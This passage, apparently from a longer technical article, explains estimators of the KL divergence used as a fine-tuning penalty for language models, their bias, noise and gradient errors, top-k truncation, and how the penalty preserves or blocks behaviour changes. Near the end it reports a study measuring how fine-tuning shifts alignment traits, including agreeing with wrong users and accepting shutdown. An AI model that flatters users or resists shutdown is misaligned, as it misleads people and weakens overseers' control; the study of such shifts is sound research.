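The main drawback is memory use. For a response of 1,000 tokens, each model produces 150 million probabilities, which take up 600 megabytes at four bytes each. A batch of 256 responses needs about 150 gigabytes per model, unless the program processes it in pieces. Storing only the log-probability of the token that appears at each position takes 4 kilobytes per response. The influential blog post *Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020) lists lower memory use and simpler code among the reasons for estimating the divergence from these log-probabilities.

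Even exact per-token values have to be averaged over the fine-tuned model's own responses to give the sequence divergence. In the earlier two-token example, that average was 0.193 nats. Averaging over stored training responses instead gives 0.450 nats if they all begin with "No" and 0.082 nats if they all begin with "Yes".

A penalty on training examples can still restrain the model well, as the self-distillation experiment on simple facts showed. But its value is not K, so the model might well exceed a bound on rare events calculated from it.

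### Three estimates from sampled responses

The usual solution is to sample responses from π, compute one number for each from its two log-probabilities, and average the results. Schulman describes three such numbers, which practitioners call k1, k2 and k3. With r = π0(y)/π(y), they are

k1 = −log r,

k2 = ½ (log r)²,

k3 = r − 1 − log r.

An estimate is unbiased if its average over all possible samples equals the true value. In the Yes-or-No question, the fine-tuned model gives the two answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the reference model gives each 0.5, and the true divergence is 0.082 nats. The three estimates behave as follows.

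| | If the answer is "Yes" | If the answer is "No" | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.336 | −0.511 | 0.082 | 0.388 |
| k2 | 0.057 | 0.130 | 0.079 | 0.034 |
| k3 | 0.051 | 0.156 | 0.082 | 0.048 |

k1 is the log-ratio from the definition of the KL divergence, so it is unbiased. It is also very noisy. Its standard deviation is nearly five times the quantity it estimates, and a batch with too many "No" answers gives a negative estimate of something that can't be negative. Bringing the typical error down to 10% of the true value takes about 2,200 answers with k1 but only 34 with k3.

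k2 is a square, so it is never negative, but it has a small bias. Schulman explains why the bias is small when the models are close. The average of k2 is a different divergence, but it has the same Fisher approximation as the KL divergence, so the two differ only in terms of third order and above.

k3 adds r − 1 to k1. Under π, r averages to 1, so the added term averages to zero and creates no bias. It is positive when k1 is negative and negative when k1 is positive, so it cancels part of the noise. Statisticians call such a term a control variate. k3 is never negative, because log r is never larger than r − 1. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) identifies the average of k3 as the "unnormalised" KL divergence, which includes the difference between the two distributions' totals. For complete probability distributions both totals are 1 and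 the difference vanishes.

Schulman tested the three estimators on pairs of normal distributions. When the true divergence was 0.005 nats, the standard deviation was 20 times the true value for k1 and 1.42 times for k2 and k3, and the bias of k2 was 0.2%. When the true divergence was 0.5 nats, the standard deviations of k1, k2 and k3 were 2, 1.73 and 1.7 times the true value, and the bias of k2 was 25%. Schulman concluded that k3 appeared strictly better.

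That conclusion doesn't carry over to every pair of models, because r has no upper limit. In the earlier example, the original model asked what the user meant half the time, and the new model does so 0.1% of the time. The reverse KL is 0.69 nats. When the new model answers directly, k3 is 0.19, and when it asks a question, k3 is 493. About 90% of samples of 100 responses contain no question, and for these the k3 estimate is 0.19, little more than a quarter of the true value. If a sample contains one question, the estimate is about 5. With k1, the same two samples give 0.69 and 0.62. k3 is therefore least reliable when training has nearly removed something the reference model did often.

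The text must also come from π. According to PyTorch's documentation for its k3 implementation, *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, k3 on tokens from any other source is still non-negative but no longer estimates the KL divergence in either direction.

### Summing exactly over the next token

For a whole response, k1 is the sum of the log-ratios at each position. Each log-ratio depends partly on which token the program happened to draw, and this part of the noise is avoidable, since both models give probabilities for all the tokens that it could have drawn. Amini and colleagues therefore replace each log-ratio with its average over every possible next token, given the text so far. That average is the exact per-token divergence, so the estimate for a response y becomes

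Σ KL(π(·|h) || π0(·|h)),

where h runs over the prompt followed by each successive part of y. The program still samples the text but no longer relies on the sampled token to measure the difference at each position. The chain rule guarantees that the estimate is unbiased, and since no term is negative, the sum can't be either. Replacing a random quantity with its average given partial information is called Rao–Blackwellisation, after the statisticians C. R. Rao and David Blackwell.

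In the two-token example, k1 is 0.336 for "Yes", 0.077 for "No thanks" and −2.12 for "No way", with a standard deviation of 0.42. The Rao–Blackwellised estimate is 0.082 for "Yes" and 0.450 for the other two responses, with a standard deviation of 0.17. Both estimators have a mean of 0.193.

The method can also detect changes that a sample misses. If fine-tuning raises the probability of a harmful opening word from one in a million to one in a thousand, only about one sampled response in a thousand will start with that word, but the exact sum includes it every time. However, the sum covers only the positions that the sampled text reaches, so it misses a change that appears only after an unusual sentence unless the model writes that sentence.

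To compare the estimates, Amini and colleagues used a GPT-2 model trained on film reviews as the reference and trained a copy of it with DPO to write positive reviews. They sampled 4,000 continuations from the copy for each of 512 review openings, which were two to eight tokens long. The table gives the average estimate in nats, with its standard deviation.

| Estimate | 1 response per prompt | 10 responses per prompt |
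|---|---|---|
| k1 | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| k3 | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
| k3 with a tuned correction | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Rao–Blackwellised | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

The Rao–Blackwellised estimate from one response was about as precise as k1 from two responses. k3 was far noisier than k1, mainly because of prompts with a neutral or negative tone. Given such a prompt, the new model occasionally wrote a negative review that the reference model would have written much more often, which made r enormous. Multiplying the correction r − 1 by a factor chosen from 1,000 samples removed the instability but gave no improvement over k1. Amini and colleagues attribute the low average of 6.28 to numerical errors in computing r. Responses too rare to appear in the sample would also lower it, as the missing questions did in the example above.

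In this test, r was the ratio for a whole response. GRPO applies k3 to each token and adds up the results, and the ratio for one token is usually much less extreme than the product of many such ratios. The figures therefore don't show how noisy GRPO's version is.

Amini and colleagues also state a theorem that Rao–Blackwellisation never increases the variance. This is true at each position separately, but it can fail for the sum. Suppose the reference model begins with A or B equally often, then finishes correctly 90% of the time after A and 10% of the time after B. The filtered distribution, which keeps only the correct responses, begins with A 90% of the time. Every response it produces is exactly twice as probable as under the reference model, so k1 is always ln 2, or 0.69, and a single sample gives the exact divergence. The Rao–Blackwellised estimate is 0.47 after A and 2.67 after B.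 Its average is correct, but it is noisier because the averaging stops the errors at the two positions from cancelling, as they do in k1. Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward pushes models towards distributions of this kind, so it is worth measuring how much Rao–Blackwellisation helps there.

The extra computation is modest. A program already has to compute the whole list of probabilities to draw a token, and Amini and colleagues show that summing over the list doesn't change how the running time grows with the number of tokens. The sum still requires extra memory.

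They then used the two estimators to train GPT-2 by reinforcement learning, with a classifier rewarding positive reviews. Over five runs with each estimator, rewards and divergences varied widely under the plain estimator but stayed consistent under the Rao–Blackwellised one. They also trained 18 models with each estimator at KL coefficients from 0.01 to 0.1, and selected those with the best reward for their divergence. The Rao–Blackwellised estimator produced 76% of these, and 95% of those with a divergence below 5 nats. This is good evidence that less noise in the penalty helps, although it comes from one small model and an easy task.

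### Why a good estimate can give a wrong gradient

Training needs the gradient of the KL divergence, meaning how fast the divergence changes as each weight changes. One might expect to get it by differentiating a good estimate. The difficulty is that the weights affect the divergence in two ways. They determine the log-ratio of each response, and they also determine how often the model produces that response. For an unbiased estimate k, the product rule gives

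∇KL = E[∇k(y)] + E[k(y) ∇log π(y)].

The ∇k term accounts for the change in the value of k for each response, and the ∇log π term accounts for the change in how often each response occurs.

If a developer puts k into the loss, the training software differentiates k only on responses it has already sampled, so it computes only E[∇k]. If the developer subtracts k from the reward, the algorithm treats k as a fixed score and computes only E[k ∇log π]. Neither placement gives the full gradient in general, and which one is correct depends on the estimator.

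In the Yes-or-No example, let z be the logit for "Yes", with the logit for "No" fixed at zero. When the probability of "Yes" is 0.7, the reverse KL rises by 0.178 nats per unit of z, so the penalty should push z down with that strength. The table shows the average gradient for each estimator and placement.

| | In the loss | In the reward |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0 | 0.178 |
| k2 | 0.178 | −0.016 |
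| k3 | 0.200 | −0.022 |

k1 is correct in the reward and has no average effect in the loss. Its gradient there is ∇log π(y), which averages to zero, as in the Fisher approximation. k2 is correct in the loss, because differentiating half the square of the log-ratio gives log[π(y)/π0(y)] ∇log π(y), the same expression that k1 produces in the reward. So k2, the only one of the three with a biased value, is also the only one that gives the right gradient in the loss. *KDRL* is one of several papers to report this reversal: *KDRL* (2025) derives it for training that combines reinforcement learning with distillation.

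k3 in the loss gives 0.200, which is the gradient of the forward KL. Its derivative is (1 − r) ∇log π(y). The part without r averages to zero, and weighting by r turns an average over π into an average over π0. What remains is −∇log π averaged over the reference model's responses, and this is how the forward KL changes. In the reward, k3 gives the reverse KL's gradient minus the forward KL's. The two nearly cancel, and in this example the result has the wrong sign, so the penalty pushes the model slightly further from the reference model.

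In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, Tang and Munos (2025) found such errors in several open-source projects and in the published pseudocode for GRPO, which puts k3 in the loss. They describe GRPO's restraining effect as incidental because it comes entirely from the correction r − 1, which was meant to reduce noise. Multiplying the correction by 2 would leave the estimate's value unbiased but double the penalty's gradient, while multiplying it by 0 would turn k3 into k1 and remove the restraint.

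In an experiment with 100 possible responses, Tang and Munos confirmed that training with k3 in the loss converges to the optimum for a forward KL penalty. This optimum can be far from the one for a reverse KL penalty. In the earlier example with three responses and β = 1, the best response has a probability of 0.06 under a reverse KL penalty and 0.47 under a forward one. A developer who believes that GRPO applies a reverse KL penalty could therefore misjudge how strongly a given β restrains the model.

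### The effect of a token on later text

Real responses have many tokens, which adds a further complication. Each token changes the text that follows, and so the positions at which the models will be compared. The full gradient of the sequence divergence is

∇K = E[ Σt (Σs≥t ℓs) ∇log π(yt|ht) ],

where ht is the text before token t, and ℓs is the log-ratio at position s. The gradient for each token thus involves the log-ratios of that token and all later ones. Many implementations compute a separate loss for each token, which keeps only the log-ratio at the same position.

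In the two-token example, the per-token gradient for the first logit is still 0.178. But lowering the probability of "Yes" makes "No" more common, and after "No" the models differ by another 0.368 nats. Accounting for this reduces the gradient to 0.101. The per-token gradient has the right sign here but is almost twice as large as it should be.

Subtracting k1 from the reward accounts for each token's effect on later penalties, provided that the algorithm credits the token with those penalties. A per-token k2 in the loss omits this effect. Differentiating the exact per-token sums also omits it, even though the sums give an unbiased value, so Amini and colleagues' gradient formula includes an additional term for the probability of the preceding text. The mismatch is greater for GRPO's per-token k3, because its gradient compares the models in the forward direction at each position but on text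 sampled from π. Tang and Munos point out that this is not the gradient of the sequence divergence in either direction.

### What the errors do in training

Tang and Munos trained Llama 3.1 8B on maths problems, using either the correct gradient of the KL penalty or k3 in the loss. Both methods reached about the same reward at a given divergence from the starting model. They suggest this is because the models stayed close to the starting model, where the forward and reverse KL nearly agree. Models trained with k1 in the loss diverged the most for a given reward, as expected of a penalty with no average effect.

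The choice mattered much more when the two models began far apart. In another experiment, Tang and Munos trained the 8B model to imitate a 70B model by minimising the reverse KL between them. Training with k3 in the loss made little progress, while the correct per-token gradient steadily reduced the divergence. The full sequence gradient reduced it faster, and methods that lower the gradient's noise sped this up further.

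Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested k1 and k3 in both the reward and the loss. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on maths problems, with KL coefficients (β) from 0.05 to 1. Putting k3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every coefficient, plausibly because it is very noisy and tends to cancel the restraint or even reverse it. Putting k1 in the loss made training unstable at several coefficients. Its gradient averages to zero but adds random noise in each batch, which a larger β amplifies.

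The remaining two options, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss, both trained stably, but k1 in the reward gave better models. At a coefficient of 0.05, its average relative gain over k3 in the loss for Qwen was 6% on maths tests and 19% on university-level physics, chemistry and biology tests. For Llama, the relative gains were 16% on maths and 4% on science. Shah and colleagues also tried adding the estimate to both the reward and the loss, which supplies both terms of the product rule. Even k3, when added to both, beat the usual k3 in the loss, and it did best of all on the science tests.

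Shah and colleagues conclude that estimators with an unbiased gradient should be the default. The mathematics supports this, but their comparison doesn't establish that bias caused the weaker scores of k3 in the loss. They compared the methods at the same β, which may not restrain a model equally under both. Models trained with k3 in the loss stayed closer to the reference model in forward KL, and a smaller β gave better scores for both methods, so k3 in the loss may have scored lower partly because it restrained the model more. Tang and Munos compared rewards at equal divergence and found little difference. In Shah and colleagues' experiment on predicting the inputs and outputs of computer programs, the best result came from using no penalty.

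The problem with k1 also appears in diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. In *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025), training with k1 sent the estimated KL divergence far below zero while the gradients grew out of control, but training with k2 remained stable. Training with k1 probably failed because the algorithm can lower k1 simply by making the sampled responses less probable. After several updates on one batch, those responses no longer represent the current model, so this effect need not average to zero.

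### Responses from an older model

When developers make several updates on one batch, or generate new responses while training continues, the responses come from an older version of the model, πold, so averaging over them doesn't give an average over the current model, π. The standard correction weights each sample by the importance ratio, π/πold. If the current model produces a token twice as often as the old one, each appearance of that token counts double.

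*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a large open model whose developers applied this correction to GRPO. They replaced the k3 term for each token with

[π(yt|ht) / πold(yt|ht)] × k3.

The ratio also corrects the gradient for each token. Since πold doesn't change during an update, the formula now contains all the dependence on the current weights, and the training software can differentiate it. Even when the two versions are identical and the ratio equals 1, the ratio's derivative isn't zero, and it supplies the missing term of the product rule. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) calls this version K3++ and shows that its gradient is exactly log[π/π0] ∇log π for each token. In the Yes-or-No example, the derivative of k3 contributes 0.286 for the answer "Yes" and the derivative of the ratio contributes 0.051, for a total of 0.336, the value of k1.

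DeepSeek's developers give a practical reason for the change. When the current model gives a token a much lower probability than the reference model does, the original k3 term pushes that probability up with a weight that has no upper limit. For a token with probability 0.001 under the current model and 0.5 under the reference model, the weight is 499, compared with 6.2 after the correction. Such tokens seldom appear in a sample, but each appearance causes a large update, and the developers report that these updates accumulate and make training unstable. They also found that the best penalty strength varied by subject, and that a weak penalty or none could work better for mathematics.

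The training library verl uses another fix, which *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* calls k3+. It takes its value from k3 and its gradient from k2. Both the value and the per-token gradient are unbiased if the responses come from the current model. With responses from an earlier version of the model, the gradient of k2 is also biased, though generally less than the gradients of k1 and k3.

Weighting each token separately doesn't correct for how often the current model would have written the preceding text, and it ignores the token's effect on later text. An unbiased sequence gradient needs the importance ratio of the whole response, which is the product of all the token ratios. For a 1,000-token response, this product is about 21,000 if every token is 1% more probable under the current model, and 0.00004 if every token is 1% less probable. A few responses would then dominate the batch. Shah and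 colleagues note that practitioners therefore use per-token ratios or none, and accept some bias.

Combining samples from an earlier version of the model, πold, with exact sums over the next token can also introduce an error. Common PPO implementations compute the log-ratio between πold and π0 and weight it by π/πold, where π is the current model. On average, this gives KL(π||π0) − KL(π||πold). Amini and colleagues explain that the subtracted term does little harm because PPO already limits how far π can move from πold. But replacing the log-ratio with an exact sum over πold's next tokens makes the estimate wrong, because the sum has to use π's probabilities.

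To see how much bias matters in practice, Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the Countdown arithmetic puzzle, using responses from a copy of the model that lagged well behind the updates. All four combinations of estimator and placement are biased in this setting. Training was unstable without a penalty, with k1 in the loss, and with k3 in the reward, but it stayed stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss. When they repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems, the same two combinations were the stable ones, and k1 in the reward scored higher than k3 in the loss on every final test.

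## Restricting the divergence to likely responses or tokens

Sampled estimates of the divergence are noisy because they depend on which responses are drawn. A developer can avoid this noise by choosing a set S of likely outputs and comparing the two models exactly, but only on S. For complete responses, S might be the distinct responses in a sample or the results of beam search, which extends several partial responses one token at a time and keeps only the most probable. For next tokens, S is usually the k most likely tokens in the vocabulary. The comparison then takes far less memory, but its result is no longer the KL divergence. The size of the error depends on how the developer treats the outputs outside S.

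### Three ways to treat the rest

Let π(rest) and π0(rest) be the total probabilities that the two models give to everything outside S. The simplest option is to drop the rest and compute

D_drop = Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π0(y)], summed over S only.

Another is to rescale each model's probabilities so that they add up to 1 within S, and take the KL divergence between the rescaled distributions. A developer can also keep one extra bin, which treats everything outside S as a single outcome:

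D_bin = D_drop + π(rest) log[π(rest)/π0(rest)].

To find what the bin leaves out, write the probability of an output y in the rest as π(rest) × π(y|rest), and likewise for π0. The log-ratio for y then splits into log[π(rest)/π0(rest)] and log[π(y|rest)/π0(y|rest)]. Averaging the first part over the rest gives the bin's term. Averaging the second gives π(rest) times the KL divergence within the rest. So

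KL(π||π0) = D_bin + π(rest) × KL(π(·|rest) || π0(·|rest)).

The last term is never negative, so D_bin can understate the divergence but never overstate it. A ceiling on rare events calculated from D_bin could therefore be too low.

Suppose there are four possible tokens, and S contains the first two. The fine-tuned model gives the four tokens probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01, and the reference model gives them 0.60, 0.30, 0.01 and 0.09. In a second example there are three possible tokens, and S again contains the first two. The fine-tuned model gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.40, 0.20 and 0.40, and the reference model gives them 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10.

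| | Four tokens | Three tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the rest | 0 | −0.243 |
| Rescale within S | 0 | 0 |
| Keep one bin | 0 | 0.311 |
| Full reverse KL | 0.176 | 0.311 |

In the four-token example, both models give the rest a total of 10%, so the bin's probability doesn't change either. But within the rest, each model prefers a different token by nine to one, a divergence of 1.76 nats. Weighted by the rest's 10% probability, this accounts for the entire true divergence.

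In the three-token example, the fine-tuned model has moved 30% of the probability out of S. Dropping the rest gives a negative number, and rescaling gives zero because both models give the first token twice the probability of the second. Grouping the rest into one bin gives the exact divergence here because the rest contains only one token. If the two models swap roles, dropping the rest gives 0.365 nats when the true divergence is 0.226, so dropping the rest can either understate or overstate the divergence. Rescaling can also overstate it, by a factor of at most 1/π(S).

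### Lists of complete responses

A list of likely complete responses usually leaves out too much probability to ignore. Suppose a model's likeliest 100-token response has an average probability of 0.9 per token. The whole response has a probability of 0.9^100, or about 0.00003. Since no other response is more probable, a list of 1,000 responses holds at most 2.7% of the total probability. Almost any difference between the models could lie in the remaining 97%. A list works better for very short outputs, such as labels.

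Machine translation researchers used this approach earlier. Minimum risk training adjusts a translation system to lower its average error. Averaging over every possible translation is infeasible, so some versions average over only the n best candidates, after rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1.

Sequence-level distillation, which Kim and Rush introduced in 2016, goes further and reduces the list to one response. Minimising the forward KL from a teacher model to a student model would mean averaging −log π(y) over all the teacher's translations. Kim and Rush instead used beam search to find a single probable translation ŷ and gave it all the teacher's probability, which leaves −log π(ŷ), the ordinary loss of supervised fine-tuning. The student can learn that translation, but the loss contains no information about how probable the alternatives were. This would make it a weak restraint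 on fine-tuning, for the same reason that Chen and colleagues' Self-SFT models moved far from the reference model while training only on the reference model's own responses.

### Short lists of next tokens

A short list works much better for next-token distributions, because language models usually put most of their probability on a few tokens. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) reports that 16 tokens held most of a teacher's probability, and that storing them took 144 MiB per batch. In *Sparse Logit Sampling*, Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) estimate that storing Llama 3's full next-token distributions for a trillion tokens of text would take 128 petabytes.

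Most tests of short lists come from distillation, where the teacher corresponds to the reference model and the student to the fine-tuned model. The formulas are the same, but a student usually starts much further from its teacher than a fine-tuned model does from its reference.

Each treatment of the rest gives training a different target. Suppose the reference model gives 0.60 and 0.30 to the two tokens in S and 0.10 to the rest, and training can set the new model's probabilities freely. These are the distributions that minimise each version:

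| Version | Token 1 | Token 2 | Rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the rest, reverse KL | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| Drop the rest, forward KL | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Rescale both models | twice token 2 | any | any |
| Keep one bin | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

With the reverse KL, each term π log(π/π0) is lowest when π equals π0/e. Dropping the terms for tokens outside the list therefore rewards the model for moving nearly two thirds of the listed tokens' probability to the unlisted ones. With the forward KL, the dropped terms would have penalised the model for giving unlisted tokens too little probability, so without them it learns to give those tokens none. Only grouping the unlisted tokens into a single bin trains the model towards the correct total probability inside and outside the list. Even then, *ResOPD* (2026) points out that the split among the unlisted tokens remains arbitrary.

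Anshumann and colleagues measured the effect of dropping all but the most likely tokens under the forward KL. They trained students with 300 million weights to imitate a teacher with 3 billion. With the full distribution, the students' average loss on text was 2.75, compared with 2.81 for ordinary training without a teacher. With only the top 12 tokens, it was 2.87, worse than having no teacher. These students were also overconfident, with an average gap of 4.7 percentage points between their confidence and their accuracy, compared with 0.7 for the full distribution. With 50 tokens, adding a bin lowered the loss from 2.80 to 2.77 and the confidence gap from 2.2 points to 0.4.

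Rescaling both models causes the opposite problem. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes*, prove that the rescaled divergence provides no gradient to correct the total probability outside the list, because adding the same number to the logit of every listed token changes that total but not the rescaled probabilities. When they trained a small Llama model (the student) this way on the top 256 tokens of a larger one (the teacher), the student ended with 7.8% of its probability outside the list, compared with 2.2% for the teacher and 4.7% for a student trained on the full distribution. Adding the ordinary loss on the training text reduced the 7.8% to 5.4%.

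The error can grow much larger when the student learns from text it wrote itself. Huang and Wei (2026), in *Tail-Aware Top-k On-Policy Distillation*, compared three measures: a rescaled reverse KL and a binned reverse KL, both on the teacher's top 16 tokens, and the log-ratio of the sampled token alone. The table gives average accuracy on six maths tests.

| Student | Rescaled | One bin | Sampled token |
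|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.4% | 38.7% | 37.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6% | 18.7% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 42.2% | 44.6% | 44.3% |

During the Qwen2.5-7B run with rescaling, the student's probability outside the list rose to about 0.6. With the bin it stayed close to zero.

Huang and Wei trace this rise to the gradient. Rescaling gives the unlisted tokens' logits no gradient, and the gradients on the listed tokens' logits sum to zero, so raising some means lowering others. Suppose a student gives two listed tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1 and the unlisted tokens a total of 0.1, but the teacher gives the second token a higher probability than the first. Lowering the first logit by 1 and raising the second by 1 takes much more from the first token than it adds to the second. After normalisation, the unlisted tokens' total rises from 0.1 to about 0.15. The student then generates more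 unlisted tokens, which lead to text where the teacher's predictions are less reliable.

The problem appeared when the student was much weaker than the teacher and the list was short (up to about 64 tokens). All the methods gave similar results when the student was already close to its teacher. A fine-tuned model starts out identical to its reference, so a rescaled penalty should do little harm at first. But if the reward begins to favour unlisted tokens, the penalty does not discourage the model from shifting probability towards them. Khanbayov and Kurban list the KL penalty towards a frozen reference model in reinforcement learning among the untested cases.

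A short list doesn't always make the student worse. When Khanbayov and Kurban trained students on stored text, a rescaled list of 1,024 tokens gave slightly better predictions than the full distribution for two Qwen3 teachers, but worse ones for three others. With text written by the student and a list of 100 tokens, the effect depended on the teacher's uncertainty about the next token. When uncertainty was fairly low, the final divergence was 0.45 nats with the list and 0.42 with the full distribution. When it was high, and more of the teacher's probability lay outside the list, the divergence was 4.03 nats with the list and 0.59 with the full distribution.

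With a bin for all other tokens, the list can be very short. Huang and Wei's student models scored an average of 30.4% with two listed tokens and 30.9% with 32. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a version of Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization that lists only the sampled token and puts everything else in the bin.

### Rare behaviour and the choice of list

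A list that covers 99% of the reference model's probability can still leave an error of more than 1%. In the exact split, the error is π(rest) times a divergence that has no upper limit. π(rest) is the probability that the fine-tuned model gives to everything outside the list, so it can also exceed 1%.

Suppose both models give two ordinary tokens probabilities of 0.70 and 0.29. The reference model spreads the remaining 1% evenly over 10,000 other tokens, so each has a probability of one in a million. One of them begins a harmful response. The fine-tuned model raises that token's probability to 0.5% and halves the probabilities of the other 9,999. If S contains the reference model's three most likely tokens, it will almost certainly miss the harmful one, and D_bin will be practically zero because both models give the tokens outside S a total of about 1%. If S instead contains the fine-tuned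 model's three most likely tokens, it includes the harmful one, and D_bin is 0.039 nats, which equals the full divergence.

Shen, Chen and Mao (2026), in *When Top-K Misses the Decision*, found a real case of this kind. They trained a 9-billion-weight Qwen3.5 model mostly on text it had generated, using one teacher for prompts that required a call to a software tool and another for prompts that required a direct answer. Each teacher supplied its 32 most likely tokens, and training minimised a Jensen–Shannon divergence between the rescaled distributions. On 500 prompts requiring a direct answer, the list covered 99.99% of the teacher's probability but included the token that opens a tool call on only 0.4% of the prompts, because the teacher gave that token an average probability of about 6 in 100 million. Training therefore seldom directly corrected the student for giving that token too much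 probability, and the student made unnecessary calls on 14.2% of prompts requiring a direct answer.

To confirm the cause, the researchers added the missing token to the list with the teacher's exact value. Adding it only at the first position hardly helped, because the student started its tool calls later in the response. Adding it at every position cut unnecessary calls to 3.7%, while adding an unrelated token of similar probability changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The correction also reduced the share of necessary calls that the student made from 91.5% to 79.1%, because the same weights produce both kinds of response.

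A bin would have shown part of this error. If the student gives the tool-call token a probability of 10% and puts the other 90% on listed tokens, the reverse KL is about 1.34 nats. Rescaling gives almost zero, and the bin gives about 0.60. The bin understates the change because it compares the student's 10% with the teacher's 0.01% for all unlisted tokens combined, rather than with the teacher's far smaller probability for the tool-call token alone.

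The direction of the divergence suggests which model the list should come from. *EMA Policy Gradient* takes it from the model whose outputs the divergence averages over. For the reverse KL this is the fine-tuned model, so the list can include behaviour that has become common. For the forward KL it is the reference model, so the list includes behaviour that may be disappearing. *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also uses the student's most likely tokens for a reverse KL, plus a bin, and found that removing the bin made results worse.

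Shen and colleagues also tried combining the top 32 tokens from each model. On the direct-answer prompts, the combined list averaged 38 tokens and always included the tool-call token. Using this list corrected that token's probability almost exactly as strongly as using the full distribution would. But the fine-tuned model's list changes during training, so a developer cannot store the reference model's values for it in advance. The combined list may also omit a token whose probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand.

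### Sampling from the rest

Anshumann and colleagues replaced the top-k list with tokens drawn at random from the teacher's distribution, because the errors of an unbiased sample tend to cancel over many training steps, while a fixed list repeats the same error at every step. If a token comes up in 3 of 50 draws, its target probability is 0.06. Unlikely tokens are drawn occasionally, and each token's target probability is correct on average. This makes the gradient unbiased under the forward KL, where the gradient for each logit is the student's probability minus the teacher's. Sampling would not work for the reverse KL, which contains the logarithm of the teacher's probability and becomes infinite for any token that was never drawn.

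Sampling an average of 12 distinct tokens per position gave the same loss as the full distribution, 2.75. The direction of the gradient differed from that of the full distribution by 4 degrees, compared with 30 degrees when using the top 300 tokens. In a larger test with an 8-billion-weight teacher and a 3-billion-weight student, the loss was 2.35 with 12 sampled tokens, 2.40 with the top 50, and 2.34 with the full distribution. Training from the stored samples was 1.7 to 2.6 times as fast as running the teacher alongside the student.

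*EMA Policy Gradient* computes the terms for the top k tokens exactly, draws one token from the rest, and multiplies that token's log-ratio by π(rest). In the four-token example, the draw gives 0.22 nats nine times out of ten and −0.22 otherwise, so it averages 0.176. The standard deviation is 0.13, compared with 0.67 for the log-ratio of a single token drawn from the whole distribution. A small correction makes the gradient unbiased too.

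The paper tested this as a penalty in reinforcement learning, with a 3-billion-weight Qwen model that answered questions using a search engine. The reference model was gradually updated towards the model being trained. Average accuracy was 34.8% with the sampled k3 penalty and 42.3% with a forward KL on 32 tokens plus a sampled one. Without the sampled token it was 42.2%, so at this list length the tokens outside the list hardly affected accuracy. Huang and Wei also found that correcting their bin with a sampled token improved maths scores by less than one point. Both results are for the task the model was learning, so they are weak evidence about rare behaviour elsewhere, which can change without affecting these scores.

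For complete responses, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator offers a similar compromise. It takes the set of distinct responses in a sample and computes

Σ [π(y)/c(y)] × log[π(y)/π0(y)],

where c(y) is the probability that y gets into the set at all. Dividing by c(y) makes up for the occasions on which a response is missing, so the estimate is unbiased as long as every response that the model can produce has some chance of inclusion. A fixed list fails this condition, since c(y) is zero for everything outside it.

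Amini and colleagues tried the estimator on their film-review models and found it as noisy as k1. They drew responses with replacement, so c(y) was 1 − (1 − π(y))^M for M draws. With ten draws, a response of probability 0.5 is almost certain to appear, and its weight is close to 0.5, as in an exact sum. A response of probability one in a million has a weight of 0.1, as in a plain average of ten samples. Nearly all long responses are this improbable, so for them the estimator is close to a plain average.

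Sampling without replacement, which never draws the same response twice, would help most when a few responses hold much of the probability. For a Yes-or-No question, two draws would cover both answers and give the exact divergence. For long responses it would make little difference, because repeats are rare. Amini and colleagues did not test this variant.

If the comparison runs on stored text, a developer can avoid both the bias and the noise by storing the internal values that the reference model multiplies by a fixed matrix in its last step to obtain all the logits. Multiplying the stored values by the same matrix recovers the whole distribution. Khanbayov and Kurban calculate that Qwen3-8B has 4,096 of these values per position, which take 8,192 bytes to store, compared with 303,872 for the full set of logits and 1,536 for a top-256 list. In a 200-step test, the resulting loss was identical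 to the one computed with the teacher (the model that produced the values) running. The method requires access to the reference model's weights, which a developer who fine-tunes an open model already has.

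## What the penalty preserves and what it prevents a model from learning

However a developer computes the KL divergence, the penalty resists any change in the model's outputs on the texts used for the comparison. Suppose a reference model gives the correct date of a battle 10% of the time and a wrong date otherwise, and fine-tuning raises the share of correct answers to 90%. The reverse KL on that question is 1.76 nats. If the reference model refuses a dangerous request 90% of the time and fine-tuning lowers this to 10%, the reverse KL is again 1.76 nats, because the formula depends only on the probabilities, not on which answer is better. Any preference for good changes over bad ones must come from the rest of the training objective or from the choice of texts.

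### Alignment after training on maths and code

Ordinary fine-tuning can improve some aspects of a model's alignment and worsen others. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four instruction-tuned models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights on maths or programming problems. They then measured 15 aspects of alignment, including whether a model refuses harmful requests, answers truthfully, agrees with users who are wrong, and accepts being shut down. Supervised fine-tuning changed these scores by an average of 5.0 percentage points, and improvements were about as common as deteriorations. The largest changes were in safety and controllability.

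Two of the models, both with 3 billion weights, were fine-tuned with a KL penalty, using the exact reverse KL over the whole vocabulary at each position in the training examples. The table covers 112 combinations of model, task and alignment measure. A score counts as shifted if a statistical test finds a clear change from the original model, and as equivalent if the test shows any change is smaller than 5 points. The remaining scores were too uncertain to classify.

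| KL coefficient | Average change | Shifted | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
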